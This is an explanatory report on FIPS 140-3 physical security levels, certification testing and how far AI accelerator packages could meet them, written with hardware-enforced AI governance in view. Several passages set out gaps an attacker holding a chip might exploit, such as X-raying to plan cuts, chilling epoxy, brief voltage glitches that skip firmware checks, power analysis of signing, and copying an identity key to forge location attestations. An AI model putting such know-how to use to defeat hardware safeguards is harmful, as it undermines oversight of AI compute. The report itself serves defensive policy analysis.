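# FIPS 140-3 physical security levels and AI accelerators

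## What FIPS 140-3 certifies and how an AI accelerator is built

FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) 140-3 is a United States government standard for hardware and software that handle cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it, and US federal agencies must follow it when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Canada's federal agencies accept the same certificates, and private companies may choose to adopt the standard. It sets four security levels, with Level 4 the highest. Part of each level concerns physical attack, in which an attacker has the device and may drill into it.

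That part has drawn interest from people who work on AI policy. Some of them want to put keys and rules inside the chips that train and run AI models, and an owner who wants to break a chip's security could have physical access to it for years.

### Modules, boundaries and levels

A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a cryptographic module. The newest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), defines a module as hardware plus software or firmware that implements security functions inside a cryptographic boundary. The vendor declares this boundary, an explicit perimeter around all the module's components, and the requirements apply to what is inside it. A module can be a box in a rack, an expansion card, one chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger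 chip (a sub-chip subsystem), so two certificates at the same level may cover very different amounts of hardware.

The boundary contains the sensitive security parameters, which are keys, passwords and related data. Both secret and public parameters matter for AI chips. Secret ones, such as private keys, are compromised if an attacker reads them. Public ones include the key that a device uses to check signatures. Anyone may read these, but ISO/IEC consider them compromised if someone modifies or replaces them without authorization.

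Zeroization means erasing these parameters so that nobody can recover them. It is the last defense in a physical attack, because a module that cannot keep an intruder out can still wipe its keys before the intruder reaches them.

The standard covers eleven areas:

- module specification: what the module is, where its boundary runs and which algorithms it uses
- interfaces: how data and commands enter and leave
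- roles, services and authentication: who may do what, and how they prove who they are
- software and firmware security: how the module checks its own code for changes
- operating environment: the operating system underneath, if there is one
- physical security
- non-invasive security: protection against attacks that infer keys from outside, for instance from power consumption
- management of sensitive security parameters, from generation to zeroization
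- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance: design, development, delivery and guidance for users
- mitigation of other attacks

A laboratory rates a module in each area that applies to it, and the overall level is the lowest of those ratings. The physical level is the rating for physical security alone. A module can therefore have a low overall level because of weak authentication or life-cycle assurance, even if its physical security is strong.

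A product's overall level can understate its physical security, as it did for the IBM 4758. This was an expansion card for servers, with a processor, memory and random number generator inside a housing that sensed and responded to tampering. Certificate #121, dated 15 November 2000, gave the card an overall Level 3, with Level 4 for physical security and self-tests, according to a copy of the government's record kept by the software company Cryptsoft. The overall level applied to the card together with one particular piece of software, CP/Q++. For the hardware, the certificate referred to an earlier one, #35.

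The level a module meets can also depend on its settings. Cryptsoft's *CMVP Main Page* has an entry from the following month for nCipher's nShield line, another family of key-protecting hardware. It was also rated Level 3 overall, but it met that level in three areas, including key management, only if the installer had set a particular flag during initialization.

The overall level can understate a module's physical security but not overstate it, because it is the minimum of the levels in the applicable areas. A module with overall Level 3 therefore has at least Level 3 physical security, provided the physical area applies to it, which it does not for pure software. For example, Certificate #5581, for the Go programming language's cryptographic library, gives an overall Level 1 and marks physical security as not applicable.

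The physical rules also depend on the module's form, which the standard calls its embodiment. There are three:

- Single-chip: one integrated circuit, which may stand alone or sit inside a product that has no physical protection of its own. A smart card chip is the usual example.
- Multiple-chip embedded: two or more connected chips built into a larger product that may itself be unprotected. Expansion cards belong here, and the IBM 4758 carried this label.
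- Multiple-chip standalone: two or more connected chips in an enclosure that is itself the protection, such as an encrypting router. The nShield products had this label, and so, a little oddly, does the Go library, since the computer it runs on counts as its physical form.

Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts, while Level 4 is meant for unguarded equipment. The government and industry group behind the first version had in mind uses ranging from routine administrative data to large money transfers and information on which lives depend, and locations ranging from guarded facilities to places with no protection. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, says the aim is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. It also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

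### Certificates and editions

A vendor that wants a certificate takes its module to an independent, accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the CMVP's reviewers accept the report, the program issues a certificate and posts it with a security policy, a public document that describes the module, its boundary and its protections. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page reviewed in November 2026, reports over 1,000 active modules and over 5,000 in total since the program began.

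FIPS 140-1, which NIST issued in 1994 to replace an earlier FIPS 140, introduced the four levels, and FIPS 140-2 kept them in 2001. A 2007 draft of the next revision proposed five levels, and NIST (2009) went back to four in a revised draft. Agreement came only after the international bodies ISO and IEC had published the 2012 edition of their own standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which grew out of FIPS 140. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019. The short document contains almost no technical requirements and refers the reader to ISO/IEC 19790 for what a module must do and to ISO/IEC 24759 for how to test it. According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2019), it relies on international standards because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography all over the world. FIPS 140-3 also added non-invasive security as a new area, which was its major change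 in substance. In February 2025 ISO and IEC replaced the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 with a third edition, which rewords and rearranges the requirements, adds some and drops others.

The CMVP has continued to use the 2012 edition. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the program's page of governing documents, still listed that edition and the 2017 edition of the test requirements when NIST updated the page in November 2025, nine months after the new edition appeared. FIPS 140-3 also says that the latest edition of each ISO document applies, which leaves the legal position slightly unclear. But the CMVP's own supplements, the SP 800-140 series, amend the 2012 and 2017 texts section by section, so a change of edition would presumably mean rewriting them. The CMVP may well make that change. Its staff took part in the working group whose feedback helped refine the new standards, according to *The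 Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*, an announcement by atsec, a testing laboratory. Between editions, the program adjusts its reading of the rules through implementation guidance. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists the most recent version under 20 November 2026.

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the CMVP's historical list in September 2026, on a timetable that NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* had set out years earlier. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that agencies may still buy and use these modules for existing systems, but new systems need modules on the active list. The move was administrative and does not mean the hardware was found to be weak. It does affect how to read the evidence, because many of the most informative certificates are now historical. The CMVP took its first FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020,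 so every module with a longer record was first certified under an older version of the standard.

### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or chips derived from them, and NVIDIA is the best-known maker.

The compute die, a rectangle of silicon that does the calculating, sits at the center of the accelerator. In the largest accelerators it measures around 800 square millimeters, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and some designs join two such dies to exceed that limit. The die usually includes a small security processor, which starts before everything else and checks the firmware that the rest of the chip will run.

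Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit around the compute die, within millimeters of it. Each stack consists of thin memory dies on top of a base die, with vertical wires running through the silicon. The stacks hold the model's weights and the data being processed while the chip works.

The compute die and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries far finer wiring than a circuit board can. The short, dense connections save power and give the compute die many more channels to its memory. *Intel EMIB and First SHIP Product* (2023) describes Intel's alternative, which joins neighboring dies with silicon bridges on an organic substrate. The interposer design also has a substrate at the bottom, which spreads the wiring out to contacts large enough for a circuit board. Some makers put a metal lid over the top, while others leave the silicon bare so that the cooler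 can touch it directly. The whole assembly, from the dies to the substrate, is called the package.

The package sits on the accelerator board, which plugs into the server. The board also carries the voltage regulators, the connectors and often a flash chip that stores firmware. A cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, sits on top of the package, and technicians have to be able to remove it for repairs. A recent accelerator gives off a kilowatt of heat or more, and most of that has to leave through the top face of the package, which a designer would also want a protective enclosure to cover.

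With this layout, the vendor could draw the cryptographic boundary around the security processor alone (as a sub-chip subsystem), around the package, or around the whole accelerator board. The board would clearly be multiple-chip embedded. The package is harder to classify because a board maker buys it as one component, but it contains many dies. A package with one compute die and six memory stacks, each with eight memory dies on a base die, has 55 dies, not counting the interposer.

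### The secrets it holds, and what governance would add

Accelerators already contain sensitive security parameters, of roughly three kinds.

The first is a device identity key, a private key unique to each chip. The chip typically stores it in, or derives it from, fuses that the factory can set only once. The chip can use the key to sign statements about itself. This is attestation, which ISO/IEC define as a process that lets an outside party securely verify a module's identity and other characteristics. The signed statements can include hash values (short fingerprints) of the firmware, configuration settings and the state of the fuses. The definition refers to an annex for the permitted methods, but that annex is new in the 2025 edition, so it is not in the text the CMVP has been using.

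The trust anchor for firmware is a public key, or a hash of one, fixed in the chip at manufacture. The security processor uses it to check that the firmware carries the maker's signature. The anchor doesn't need to be secret, but an attacker who could replace it could make the chip accept any firmware.

Session keys are short-lived keys that encrypt the data passing between an accelerator and a server's main processor, or between two accelerators. The two devices agree on the keys and keep them in ordinary working memory, where they are lost when the power goes off.

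The chip's owner normally wants all of these to stay safe, because they protect the owner's data or that of the owner's customers. A governed accelerator, as the term is used here, is an AI chip built to enforce or report on rules about its use, even against the wishes of whoever holds it. It might stop working when a license expires, block connections to clusters above a certain size, or report its location. It would also need to contain the rules, a public key belonging to whoever may change them, and probably a counter or clock that the owner cannot turn back. These additions would need protection from the person with the best access to the hardware.

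Parts of this are close to commercial practice. NVIDIA has announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programs, with closer oversight of how buyers deploy and access its technology. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported on 30 November 2026 that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's data-center GPUs will have to prove where the hardware is. That requirement applies to companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose. If a regulator relied on the chip's signed reports instead, much of the security would depend on keeping the identity key secret, because an operator who copied it out of one accelerator could sign reports in that accelerator's name from anywhere.

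Anyone who proposes using FIPS 140-3 to assess an AI accelerator needs to answer three questions. The first is which of the four physical security levels the accelerator could reach, given its heat, its size and how it is assembled. The second is what a testing laboratory would do to it before it could be certified. The third is how well products already certified at each level have resisted attempts by people outside the laboratory to break into them.

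## What each physical security level requires

The physical requirements of FIPS 140-3 are in one clause of ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which ISO sells. According to FIPS 140-3, NIST's supplements amend only the ISO standard's annexes and the separate test requirements, so the physical clause applies as ISO wrote it.

The best free guides to its wording are two drafts that NIST published in 2007 and 2009, when it still planned to write the requirements itself. According to atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and ISO Standards*, ISO decided in 2008 to revise its standard and keep it as close as possible to the eventual FIPS 140-3. The later draft, NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), has the same four levels as the final standard and sets separate requirements for each embodiment.

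The final text differs from that draft on temperature and voltage. The changes appear in atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), a list of differences from FIPS 140-2, and in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for companies that build products around an AMD chip.

The table follows the 2009 draft, except that the temperature, voltage and fault rules come from atsec's list. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Potting means filling an assembly with resin that hardens around the parts.

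| Level | Every hardware module | Single chip | Multiple-chip embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | Nothing further | A production-grade enclosure or cover, if the module has one |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; opaque or translucent covering; no view inside through vents | Tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Tamper-evident coating, potting or enclosure, or a metal or hard plastic case; pick-resistant locks or seals on any doors and covers |
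| 3 | Zeroization when someone opens a door or cover; vents that stop probes; individually identifiable seals; EFP or EFT | Hard, opaque, tamper-evident coating, or an enclosure that an intruder could probably not remove or penetrate without wrecking the module | Hard, opaque coating or potting over the circuitry, or a strong enclosure of the same kind |
| 4 | EFP; protection against induced faults | Hard, opaque, removal-resistant coating | Tamper-detection envelope, with circuitry that zeroizes the module on a breach |

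Environmental failure protection (EFP) uses sensors to shut the module down or erase its keys when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range. In environmental failure testing (EFT), a laboratory shows that the module stays secure outside that range without such sensors.

### Levels 1 and 2

At Level 1, the protective coating shields the circuitry from environmental damage. Someone must erase the unprotected keys when the module goes in for maintenance, but NIST's 2009 draft lets the operator do this by following a procedure. Commercial accelerators use production-grade parts, so they would presumably meet Level 1's physical requirements as sold.

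Level 2 adds tamper evidence. An attacker should have to break a coating or seal to reach the keys, and the break should be visible. The draft allows seals only between adjoining solid surfaces. It also requires a covering that hides the module's critical parts in visible light, defined as wavelengths of 400 to 750 nanometers. The layout should not be visible through the ventilation slits, even with a lamp.

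X-rays are outside that range. The fifth level in NIST's 2007 draft would also have required modules to be opaque to X-rays and thermal imaging. NIST dropped both the level and the requirement, and atsec's list of changes doesn't indicate that ISO restored the requirement. An attacker could therefore X-ray even a Level 4 module to plan where to cut, without violating any assumption in the requirements.

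Tamper evidence, such as a torn seal, reveals an attack only when an inspector sees it, and by then the attacker may have copied the keys. Higher levels add other defenses but still require tamper evidence. Both drafts contain the sentence "Tamper detection and tamper response are not substitutes for tamper evidence."

### Level 3

Level 3 requires harder materials. A single chip needs a coating such as hard epoxy, and an embedded module needs a hard coating or potting over all its circuitry. The vendor can instead use a strong enclosure if an attempt to remove or penetrate it has a high probability of causing serious damage.

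NIST's 2009 draft explains that "serious damage" means the module will not function. This does not guarantee that the module's secrets are destroyed. A secret stored in fuses can remain intact after the chip stops working, and an attacker with a good enough microscope may be able to read the fuses without switching the chip on.

The draft gives no figure for hardness. According to slides from ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, the CMVP's guidance for FIPS 140-2 defined hardness by tests that covered a range of temperatures but left out drilling, milling and grinding.

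Temperature matters because resins soften when heated. One attendee's notes on a talk, *Randall Easter, NIST, Security Testing, Security Management & Assurance Group* (2014), give the example of an epoxy-covered device left on a car's dashboard in summer. According to the notes, ISO/IEC 19790 added testing at the extremes of the temperature range that the vendor claims for the module, and modules should also be tested over the range they meet in shipping. If a vendor claims only room temperature, the security policy must record that. An accelerator vendor could hardly claim only room temperature, so any coating on the package would have to stay hard while hot.

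Level 3 also introduces tamper response, but only for modules that people can open. If a module has a door, a removable cover or a maintenance access interface (any route the vendor provides for authorized people to get inside), it needs circuitry that zeroizes the module as soon as someone uses that route. The circuitry has to keep working as long as the module contains keys. A module potted solid, with no cover, can reach Level 3 without this circuitry.

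For an accelerator, which of these applies would depend on where the vendor draws the cryptographic boundary. If the vendor declared the whole board as the cryptographic module, with the cold plate as part of its enclosure, lifting the plate for a repair would count as removing a cover, and the board would have to erase its keys. If the boundary ran around the package alone, the plate would be outside it, and technicians could remove it without triggering erasure.

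The Level 2 rule on vents is meant to stop someone from looking in, while the Level 3 rule is meant to stop someone from reaching in with a probe. NIST's 2007 draft gave the example of a vent with at least one 90-degree bend, and the 2009 draft refers to stopping a single articulated probe. Level 3 seals also need unique numbers or some other individual mark, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace one with an identical seal.

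A buyer can ask for Level 3 physical security without asking for Level 3 throughout. According to the notes on Easter's talk, the US postal authorities wanted postage meters to meet Level 3 for physical security and Level 2 for everything else, because they were more concerned about people breaking into the meters than about role-based access control. An authority that set rules for governed accelerators could also specify the physical level separately.

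### Level 4 for a single chip and for several chips

The requirements for single chips and embedded modules of several chips diverge at Level 4, where a single chip can meet them with a passive coating but an embedded module needs an active system that senses an intrusion and erases the keys. FIPS 140-2 made the same distinction.

At Level 4, NIST's 2009 draft requires the coating on a single chip to be hard enough, and stick well enough, that peeling or prying it off will probably leave the chip unable to function. A solvent that can dissolve the coating must also be likely to dissolve or seriously damage the chip. The draft doesn't require the coating to have a sensor or power supply, or the keys to be erased when it comes off. The "will not function" test therefore has the same weakness at Level 4 as at Level 3.

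An embedded module needs a tamper-detection envelope around its potting or enclosure. The draft's examples include a flexible printed circuit with conductors in a serpentine pattern, a package wound with wire, and a brittle circuit. In the serpentine design, a thin conductor folds back and forth across the whole surface, so a drill is likely to cut it or short it to an adjacent trace. A monitoring circuit detects the electrical change.

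The envelope must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving deep enough to reach or modify the contents. The circuitry must monitor the envelope continuously and zeroize the module immediately on a breach. As at Level 3, the circuitry must keep working as long as the module contains keys, even while the module is unplugged in a warehouse or a truck. In practice, the module therefore needs a battery or another power source independent of the server.

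The wiring probably explains the difference. Connections inside one chip are microscopic and lie in the silicon or just above it. Connections between chips run through a board or an interposer, where an attacker has more room to place a probe. A coating that destroys a single chip's circuitry when removed might come off a board and leave the wiring usable.

For an AI accelerator, this makes the embodiment one of the most important entries on the certificate. A package classed as a single chip would need a suitable coating for the physical part of Level 4, plus the voltage, temperature and fault protections. The same package classed as multiple-chip embedded would need a sensing layer on every side, including the side where a kilowatt of heat has to leave. The certificates show how the CMVP has classed packages with several dies.

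The ISO text may no longer contain the coating option. atsec's one-page summary of the current requirements lists a tamper detection and response envelope, EFP and fault injection mitigation for Level 4, but no coating. AMD describes Level 4 as extending detection and response to the entire enclosure. Read literally, these descriptions would mean that a single chip cannot meet Level 4 with passive protection alone.

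The 2012 text almost certainly keeps the asymmetry, because the evidence for it is stronger. Both of NIST's drafts keep the coating for single chips. An introductory sentence in the 2009 draft describes Level 4 in almost the same words as AMD and doesn't mention the coating, but the detailed requirements a few pages later allow it. The short summaries probably leave out the same exception. atsec's list of changes from FIPS 140-2 has three items under the general physical requirements, covering seals, EFP or EFT at Level 3, and EFP and induced faults at Level 4. It doesn't include the loss of the coating option, which would have been a much bigger change than any of these. A vendor planning a Level 4 single-chip design should still confirm in the purchased standard that the coating is allowed before spending money on one.

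In its 2007 draft, NIST proposed requiring Level 5 embedded modules to protect their tamper response circuitry against attacks that suddenly and catastrophically disable it before it can act, or to keep the keys safe if such an attack succeeds. NIST dropped this requirement from its 2009 draft, and it is not on atsec's list either. An owner with several identical accelerators could practice the attack on some before trying it on their actual target.

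### Who supplies the protection, and what it erases

Chip makers may not supply the coating or enclosure. AMD's primer describes a chip that combines processor cores with programmable logic. The chip can monitor for some kinds of tampering and erase a key in battery-backed memory, but the customer must build the monitoring block into its own design, and AMD leaves coatings and enclosures to the equipment manufacturer. A physical security level therefore applies to the finished module, which does not qualify just because it contains a capable chip.

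FIPS 140-3 puts its zeroization rules under security parameter management rather than physical security, but they determine what a tamper response achieves. At Level 1, an operator may zeroize the module by following a procedure. From Level 2, according to NIST's 2009 draft, the module must perform the erasure itself and report when it has finished. At Level 4, the erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt.

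According to atsec, FIPS 140-3 also extends zeroization to all unprotected sensitive security parameters, whereas the earlier standard covered only the critical ones, such as private keys. At Level 4, the module must also erase protected parameters and return to its factory state.

These rules are awkward to apply to an accelerator. Its session keys are easy to erase, but its identity key may be stored in fuses that can be set only once. The chip can destroy that key by setting the remaining fuses, but it could not then return to its factory state, which included a working identity.

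### Voltage, temperature and induced faults

A chip works correctly only within certain ranges of voltage and temperature. Outside those ranges, it may make errors that an attacker can exploit. For example, a brief drop in supply voltage at the right moment may make a processor skip the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware. A governed accelerator would be exposed to such attacks because its holder controls both its power supply and its cooling.

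In NIST's 2009 draft, environmental failure protection (EFP) circuitry continuously measures temperature and voltage. When either leaves the vendor's stated normal range, the circuitry must shut the module down or immediately zeroize it.

EFT requires no extra hardware. It combines analysis, simulation and testing to give reasonable assurance that a failure outside the normal range will not compromise security. The draft sets a temperature range of −100 to +200 degrees Celsius. The test stops early if the module shuts down, zeroizes or enters a failure mode. Testers also gradually lower the voltage below the normal range, gradually raise it above that range, and reverse the polarity.

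The test changes voltage "gradually", but a voltage attack is usually sudden and may last less than a microsecond, so a module could pass a slow sweep and still fail against a short pulse. EFP sensors might miss the pulse too, since the draft sets no minimum speed for them. Protection against induced faults is a separate requirement that applies only at Level 4.

FIPS 140-2 and the 2009 draft of FIPS 140-3 required environmental failure protection (EFP) or environmental failure testing (EFT) at Level 4 and neither at Level 3. In the final standard, atsec lists EFP or EFT as mandatory at Level 3, and both EFP and fault protection as mandatory at Level 4, where EFT alone no longer suffices. NIST's 2007 draft had reserved compulsory EFP and protection against faults from electrostatic discharge and electromagnetic radiation for Level 5, which NIST later abandoned. Level 4 therefore now includes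 some of what the draft required at Level 5.

The CMVP is still working out how to apply the environmental rules. On 20 November 2026 it added an item called "Environmental Testing" to its implementation guidance, according to NIST's log of announcements. The item is numbered 7.4.A, so it falls under the part of the standard that covers EFP and EFT.

### Comparing certificates from FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3

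Because of these changes, the same physical level has slightly different requirements under the two standards. A Level 3 certificate under FIPS 140-2 may cover a module that no laboratory tested outside its normal voltage and temperature range. Some modules are exceptions, since the ICMC slides on FIPS 140-2 guidance include an entry for "Level 3 + EFP/EFT". A Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2 may cover a module that passed EFT but has no voltage or temperature sensors.

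atsec also counted the assertions, the individual statements that a laboratory checks, in each area. For physical security the counts are:

| Physical level | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | 41 | 62 |
| 4 | 68 | 76 |

The number of Level 3 assertions grew by about half, far more than at any other level. The counts are only a rough measure of difficulty, because a new edition can split one requirement into several assertions without making it stricter. They also cover all three embodiments, so no single module has to meet every assertion. But the increase is consistent with the text, which added the environmental requirement and the rule about seals to Level 3. AMD describes the seal rule as a move to Level 3, and NIST's drafts show such a move, with numbered seals required at Level 2 in 2007 and at Level 3 in 2009.

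Level 3 now covers an accelerator's power supply as well as its casing. A coating that would have met the old standard is no longer enough, and the vendor also has to add sensors or show by testing that the chip fails safely.

### Non-invasive security

An attacker can sometimes extract information from a module without opening it. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary with the data it processes, and sometimes its processing time does too. In simple power analysis, the attacker identifies individual operations in one recording of the chip's power use. Differential power analysis uses statistics over many recordings to extract a key from variations too small to see in any one of them.

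FIPS 140-3 covers these attacks separately from physical security. NIST's 2007 draft phased in defenses by type of attack, with timing at Level 3, power analysis at Level 4 and electromagnetic emissions at Level 5. The 2009 draft instead listed the attacks in an annex. Level 3 modules had to defend against them and document how, and Level 4 modules also had to pass tests. These requirements were mandatory only for single chips and optional for other hardware. According to atsec's summary, the final standard requires documentation of the countermeasures at Levels 1 and 2 and testing of them at Levels 3 and 4.

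Testing for non-invasive security depends on an annex that the CMVP controls. Each national authority can replace the annexes of ISO/IEC 19790, and NIST's replacement for Annex F, SP 800-140F, is supposed to state the approved test metrics. NIST approved none when it issued the document in 2020, so vendors had nothing to be tested against, and many certificates mark the area as not applicable. A vendor with countermeasures can describe them under the area for mitigation of other attacks. NIST's log lists no new or updated guidance on non-invasive security from July 2023 to November 2026.

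The overall level ignores areas that do not apply, so a module can be certified at overall Level 3 or Level 4 even if no laboratory has measured how much its power consumption reveals about its keys. This is a serious omission for a governed accelerator, because its holder can attach instruments to the power supply and record for months. The signing operations that use the identity key are an obvious target.

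atsec counted only six assertions for non-invasive security at Level 4, compared with 76 for physical security.

### The 2025 edition of the ISO standard

The published evidence does not show that the 2025 edition changed the substance of any physical requirement. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) describes the changes to the main requirements only in general terms and does not single out physical security. The overall structure is the same, with headings that still include separate requirements for each embodiment, environmental failure protection features and environmental failure testing procedures, but individual requirements under those headings may have changed.

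Carolyn French, the standard's lead editor, presented the new edition at ICMC in 2025. According to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), the edition's new concepts include secure containers, protected passwords, device attestation and localized error states. Attestation matters for a governed accelerator, but none of these four concepts is a physical protection.

The foreword is more specific about non-invasive attacks. Annex F now includes ISO/IEC 17825, which, according to atsec, specifies the metrics for testing defenses against these attacks at Levels 3 and 4. If the CMVP moved to the 2025 edition and kept that annex, laboratories would have metrics to use, and vendors would lose their main reason for marking the area as not applicable. But the CMVP could replace the annex, as it did with the 2012 edition.

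## How a laboratory tests physical security

A vendor chooses the laboratory that tests its module and signs a contract with it, so the laboratory has a commercial reason to keep the vendor happy. The CMVP limits the work to laboratories accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, a US government scheme, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). Assessors visit the laboratory for two or three days and may give it a sample product to test. At least two of its testers must have passed a written exam of about a hundred questions, some on physical security, and they retake it every four years.

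The CMVP also gives laboratories penalty points for bad work. A laboratory can receive five points if a module it passed turns out to have a security flaw. If a laboratory receives 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation.

### From contract to test report

The vendor sends the laboratory the module and its documentation, or sets the module up for testing at the vendor's site. Testing on site might suit an accelerator that runs only in a particular liquid-cooled server. The laboratory can then add the module to a public list of products under test. Listing is voluntary, and the CMVP removes an entry after 18 months.

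The tests come from ISO/IEC 24759:2017, which divides the requirements of ISO/IEC 19790 into numbered assertions. For each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the tests the laboratory must carry out. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), which is SP 800-140, the first of the CMVP's supplements, sets out NIST's changes to the ISO text. In physical security it changes only three assertions, which cover the hardness of coatings, the sensors for temperature and voltage, and environmental testing of modules without such sensors. The ISO tests for seals, covers and tamper-detection envelopes are unchanged.

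The assertion on hardness, AS07.26, is typical. The vendor describes the material's hardness, explains why it is appropriate for the design, and states the module's temperature range in the security policy. The tester then compares the material with the description and checks its hardness at both ends of the range, which must cover operation, storage, and shipping.

For each test, the CMVP requires the laboratory to describe its method and tools and summarize what it found, not just report a yes or no. The laboratory can ask the CMVP at any point if it is unsure how the standard applies to an unusual module, and it might have to do so for a package that contains dozens of dies.

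If the module fails a test, the laboratory tells the vendor, who corrects the design or the documentation and resubmits the module. A certificate therefore shows that the final version passed, but not how many earlier versions failed.

### The physical tests

Most of the tools NIST suggests for physical testing would fit in a toolbox. They include craft knives, a magnifying glass, a rotary tool with cutting and drilling bits, jeweler's screwdrivers, dental picks and mirrors, a razor saw, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant. For electrical and environmental tests, the list also includes a multimeter, a variable power supply, an oscilloscope or logic analyzer, and a temperature chamber. A laboratory may use other tools, but NIST's list has no X-ray machine, electron microscope or laser for inducing faults.

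To test opacity, the tester shines a strong visible light on the module and tries to see the circuitry through the covering or vents. To test a seal, the tester tries to lift it and put it back without leaving a mark. The tester presumably uses the knives, heat gun and coolant for this, since heat softens many adhesives and cold makes some brittle.

SP 800-140 sets no minimum hardness, so the tester checks the material against the vendor's own claims. A vendor that claims a narrow temperature range faces an easier test.

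If the module has a removable cover or a tamper-detection envelope, the tester also has to check that opening or breaching it erases the keys. Schaffer describes the steps for a module that zeroizes on command, and a test of tamper response would presumably follow the same ones:

1. The tester finds out which keys and other sensitive security parameters the module contains.
2. The tester triggers zeroization.
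3. The tester tries to perform a cryptographic operation with each unprotected parameter and confirms that none of them works.
4. The tester confirms that the erasure was too fast for an attacker to get the parameters first.

These steps show that the module can no longer use a key, but they do not rule out a trace in the memory cells that an attacker might read with laboratory equipment. A separate assertion requires that nobody can retrieve a zeroized parameter, though the tester checks this from the vendor's documentation and reasoning. The vendor has the burden of proof, and the tester must ask for more information if anything is unclear.

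The rules also exempt an outer module from erasing keys held inside another certified module embedded in it. A board maker could therefore build an accelerator board around a security processor that has its own certificate, and certify the board without making it erase the processor's keys when opened. This exemption would presumably not apply at Level 4, which requires the module to erase protected parameters too.

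To test environmental failure protection (EFP), the tester takes the temperature and voltage outside the module's normal range and checks that the module shuts down or zeroizes. The vendor chooses which and must state the choice in the security policy.

For environmental failure testing (EFT), the tester starts within the normal temperature range and cools the module until it shuts down or zeroizes. The tester then heats it until it shuts down, enters an error state or zeroizes. The assertion for this test, AS07.81, gives no temperatures, though NIST's 2009 draft did.

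The temperature range probably still has an outer limit, however. The instructions to vendors allow a third result, in which the module continues to work normally, and a test could end that way only if the range stopped somewhere. The instructions refer to another assertion, AS07.82, for the range, which NIST did not change. That assertion may still contain the draft's limits of −100 and +200 degrees Celsius, so a vendor that chooses EFT should check the ISO text before designing for a particular range.

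### The nShield 5s as an example

The only public account of the physical tests is a short summary in the module's security policy. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) covers a PCI Express card that stores keys and uses them to encrypt and sign data for other computers. The card is a multiple-chip embedded module, as an accelerator board would be, and is rated Level 3 both overall and for physical security. The cryptographic boundary follows the heat sink and the outer edge of the potting on both sides of the circuit board.

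The card's physical protection is hard, opaque epoxy, which the owner should inspect for damage every month. Entrust chose EFP for both temperature and voltage:

| Condition | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 2 °C | Shutdown |
| High temperature | 95 °C | Shutdown |
| Low voltage | 8 V | Shutdown |
| High voltage | 14.5 V | Shutdown |

The voltage limits are on either side of the 12 volts that a PCI Express slot supplies. The laboratory tested hardness at 0 and 95 °C. The published results do not show how well the epoxy would hold up outside that temperature range, for instance if an attacker chilled it with spray coolant until it became brittle.

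The only zeroization method in the policy is a factory reset, which an operator has to start. The policy mentions no circuit that would erase the keys if someone cut through the epoxy. Level 3 doesn't require such a circuit for a module that is potted solid and has no cover to open. The temperature and voltage sensors don't erase anything, so whatever the card keeps in flash memory is still there after a shutdown.

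The security policy also leaves out how hard the epoxy is, which tools the testers used, how long they worked and how many cards they damaged. The laboratory writes a separate physical test report, but laboratories and the CMVP must keep such reports confidential. A regulator that wanted to rely on a Level 3 certificate for a governed accelerator would learn more from that report than from the policy, and could make access to it a condition of approval.

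### What the tests leave out

Under FIPS 140-3, testers check whether a module meets each assertion, and the laboratory reports on each test separately. No step requires them to combine several small weaknesses into one attack, and the standard does not require anyone to give a team of attackers a budget and several months to extract a key by any means they can find. A module could therefore pass every test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who X-rays it to find a thin spot in its potting, chills the epoxy there, cuts through it and places a probe on the wiring underneath.

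Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, deals with attacks more directly. Its evaluators look for ways to break the product, try them, and score the effort each one takes, based on the time, equipment, skill, knowledge of the design, and access to the product that the attacker needs. A product fails if an attack succeeds with less effort than its target rating allows. Smart card chips commonly have the highest rating, which requires resistance to attackers with "high" attack potential. The rating gives a buyer a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take, which a FIPS 140-3 level does not, but it covers only the attacks that the evaluators thought of and had time to try.

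### Review and certification

Once the module has passed, the laboratory sends the CMVP its report and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages that follow:

- Cost recovery: NIST collects its fee.
- Pending resubmission: the CMVP has looked quickly at the report and returned it, and the laboratory is correcting it.
- Pending review: the report waits for a reviewer to become available.
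- Review: CMVP staff read the report and prepare comments.
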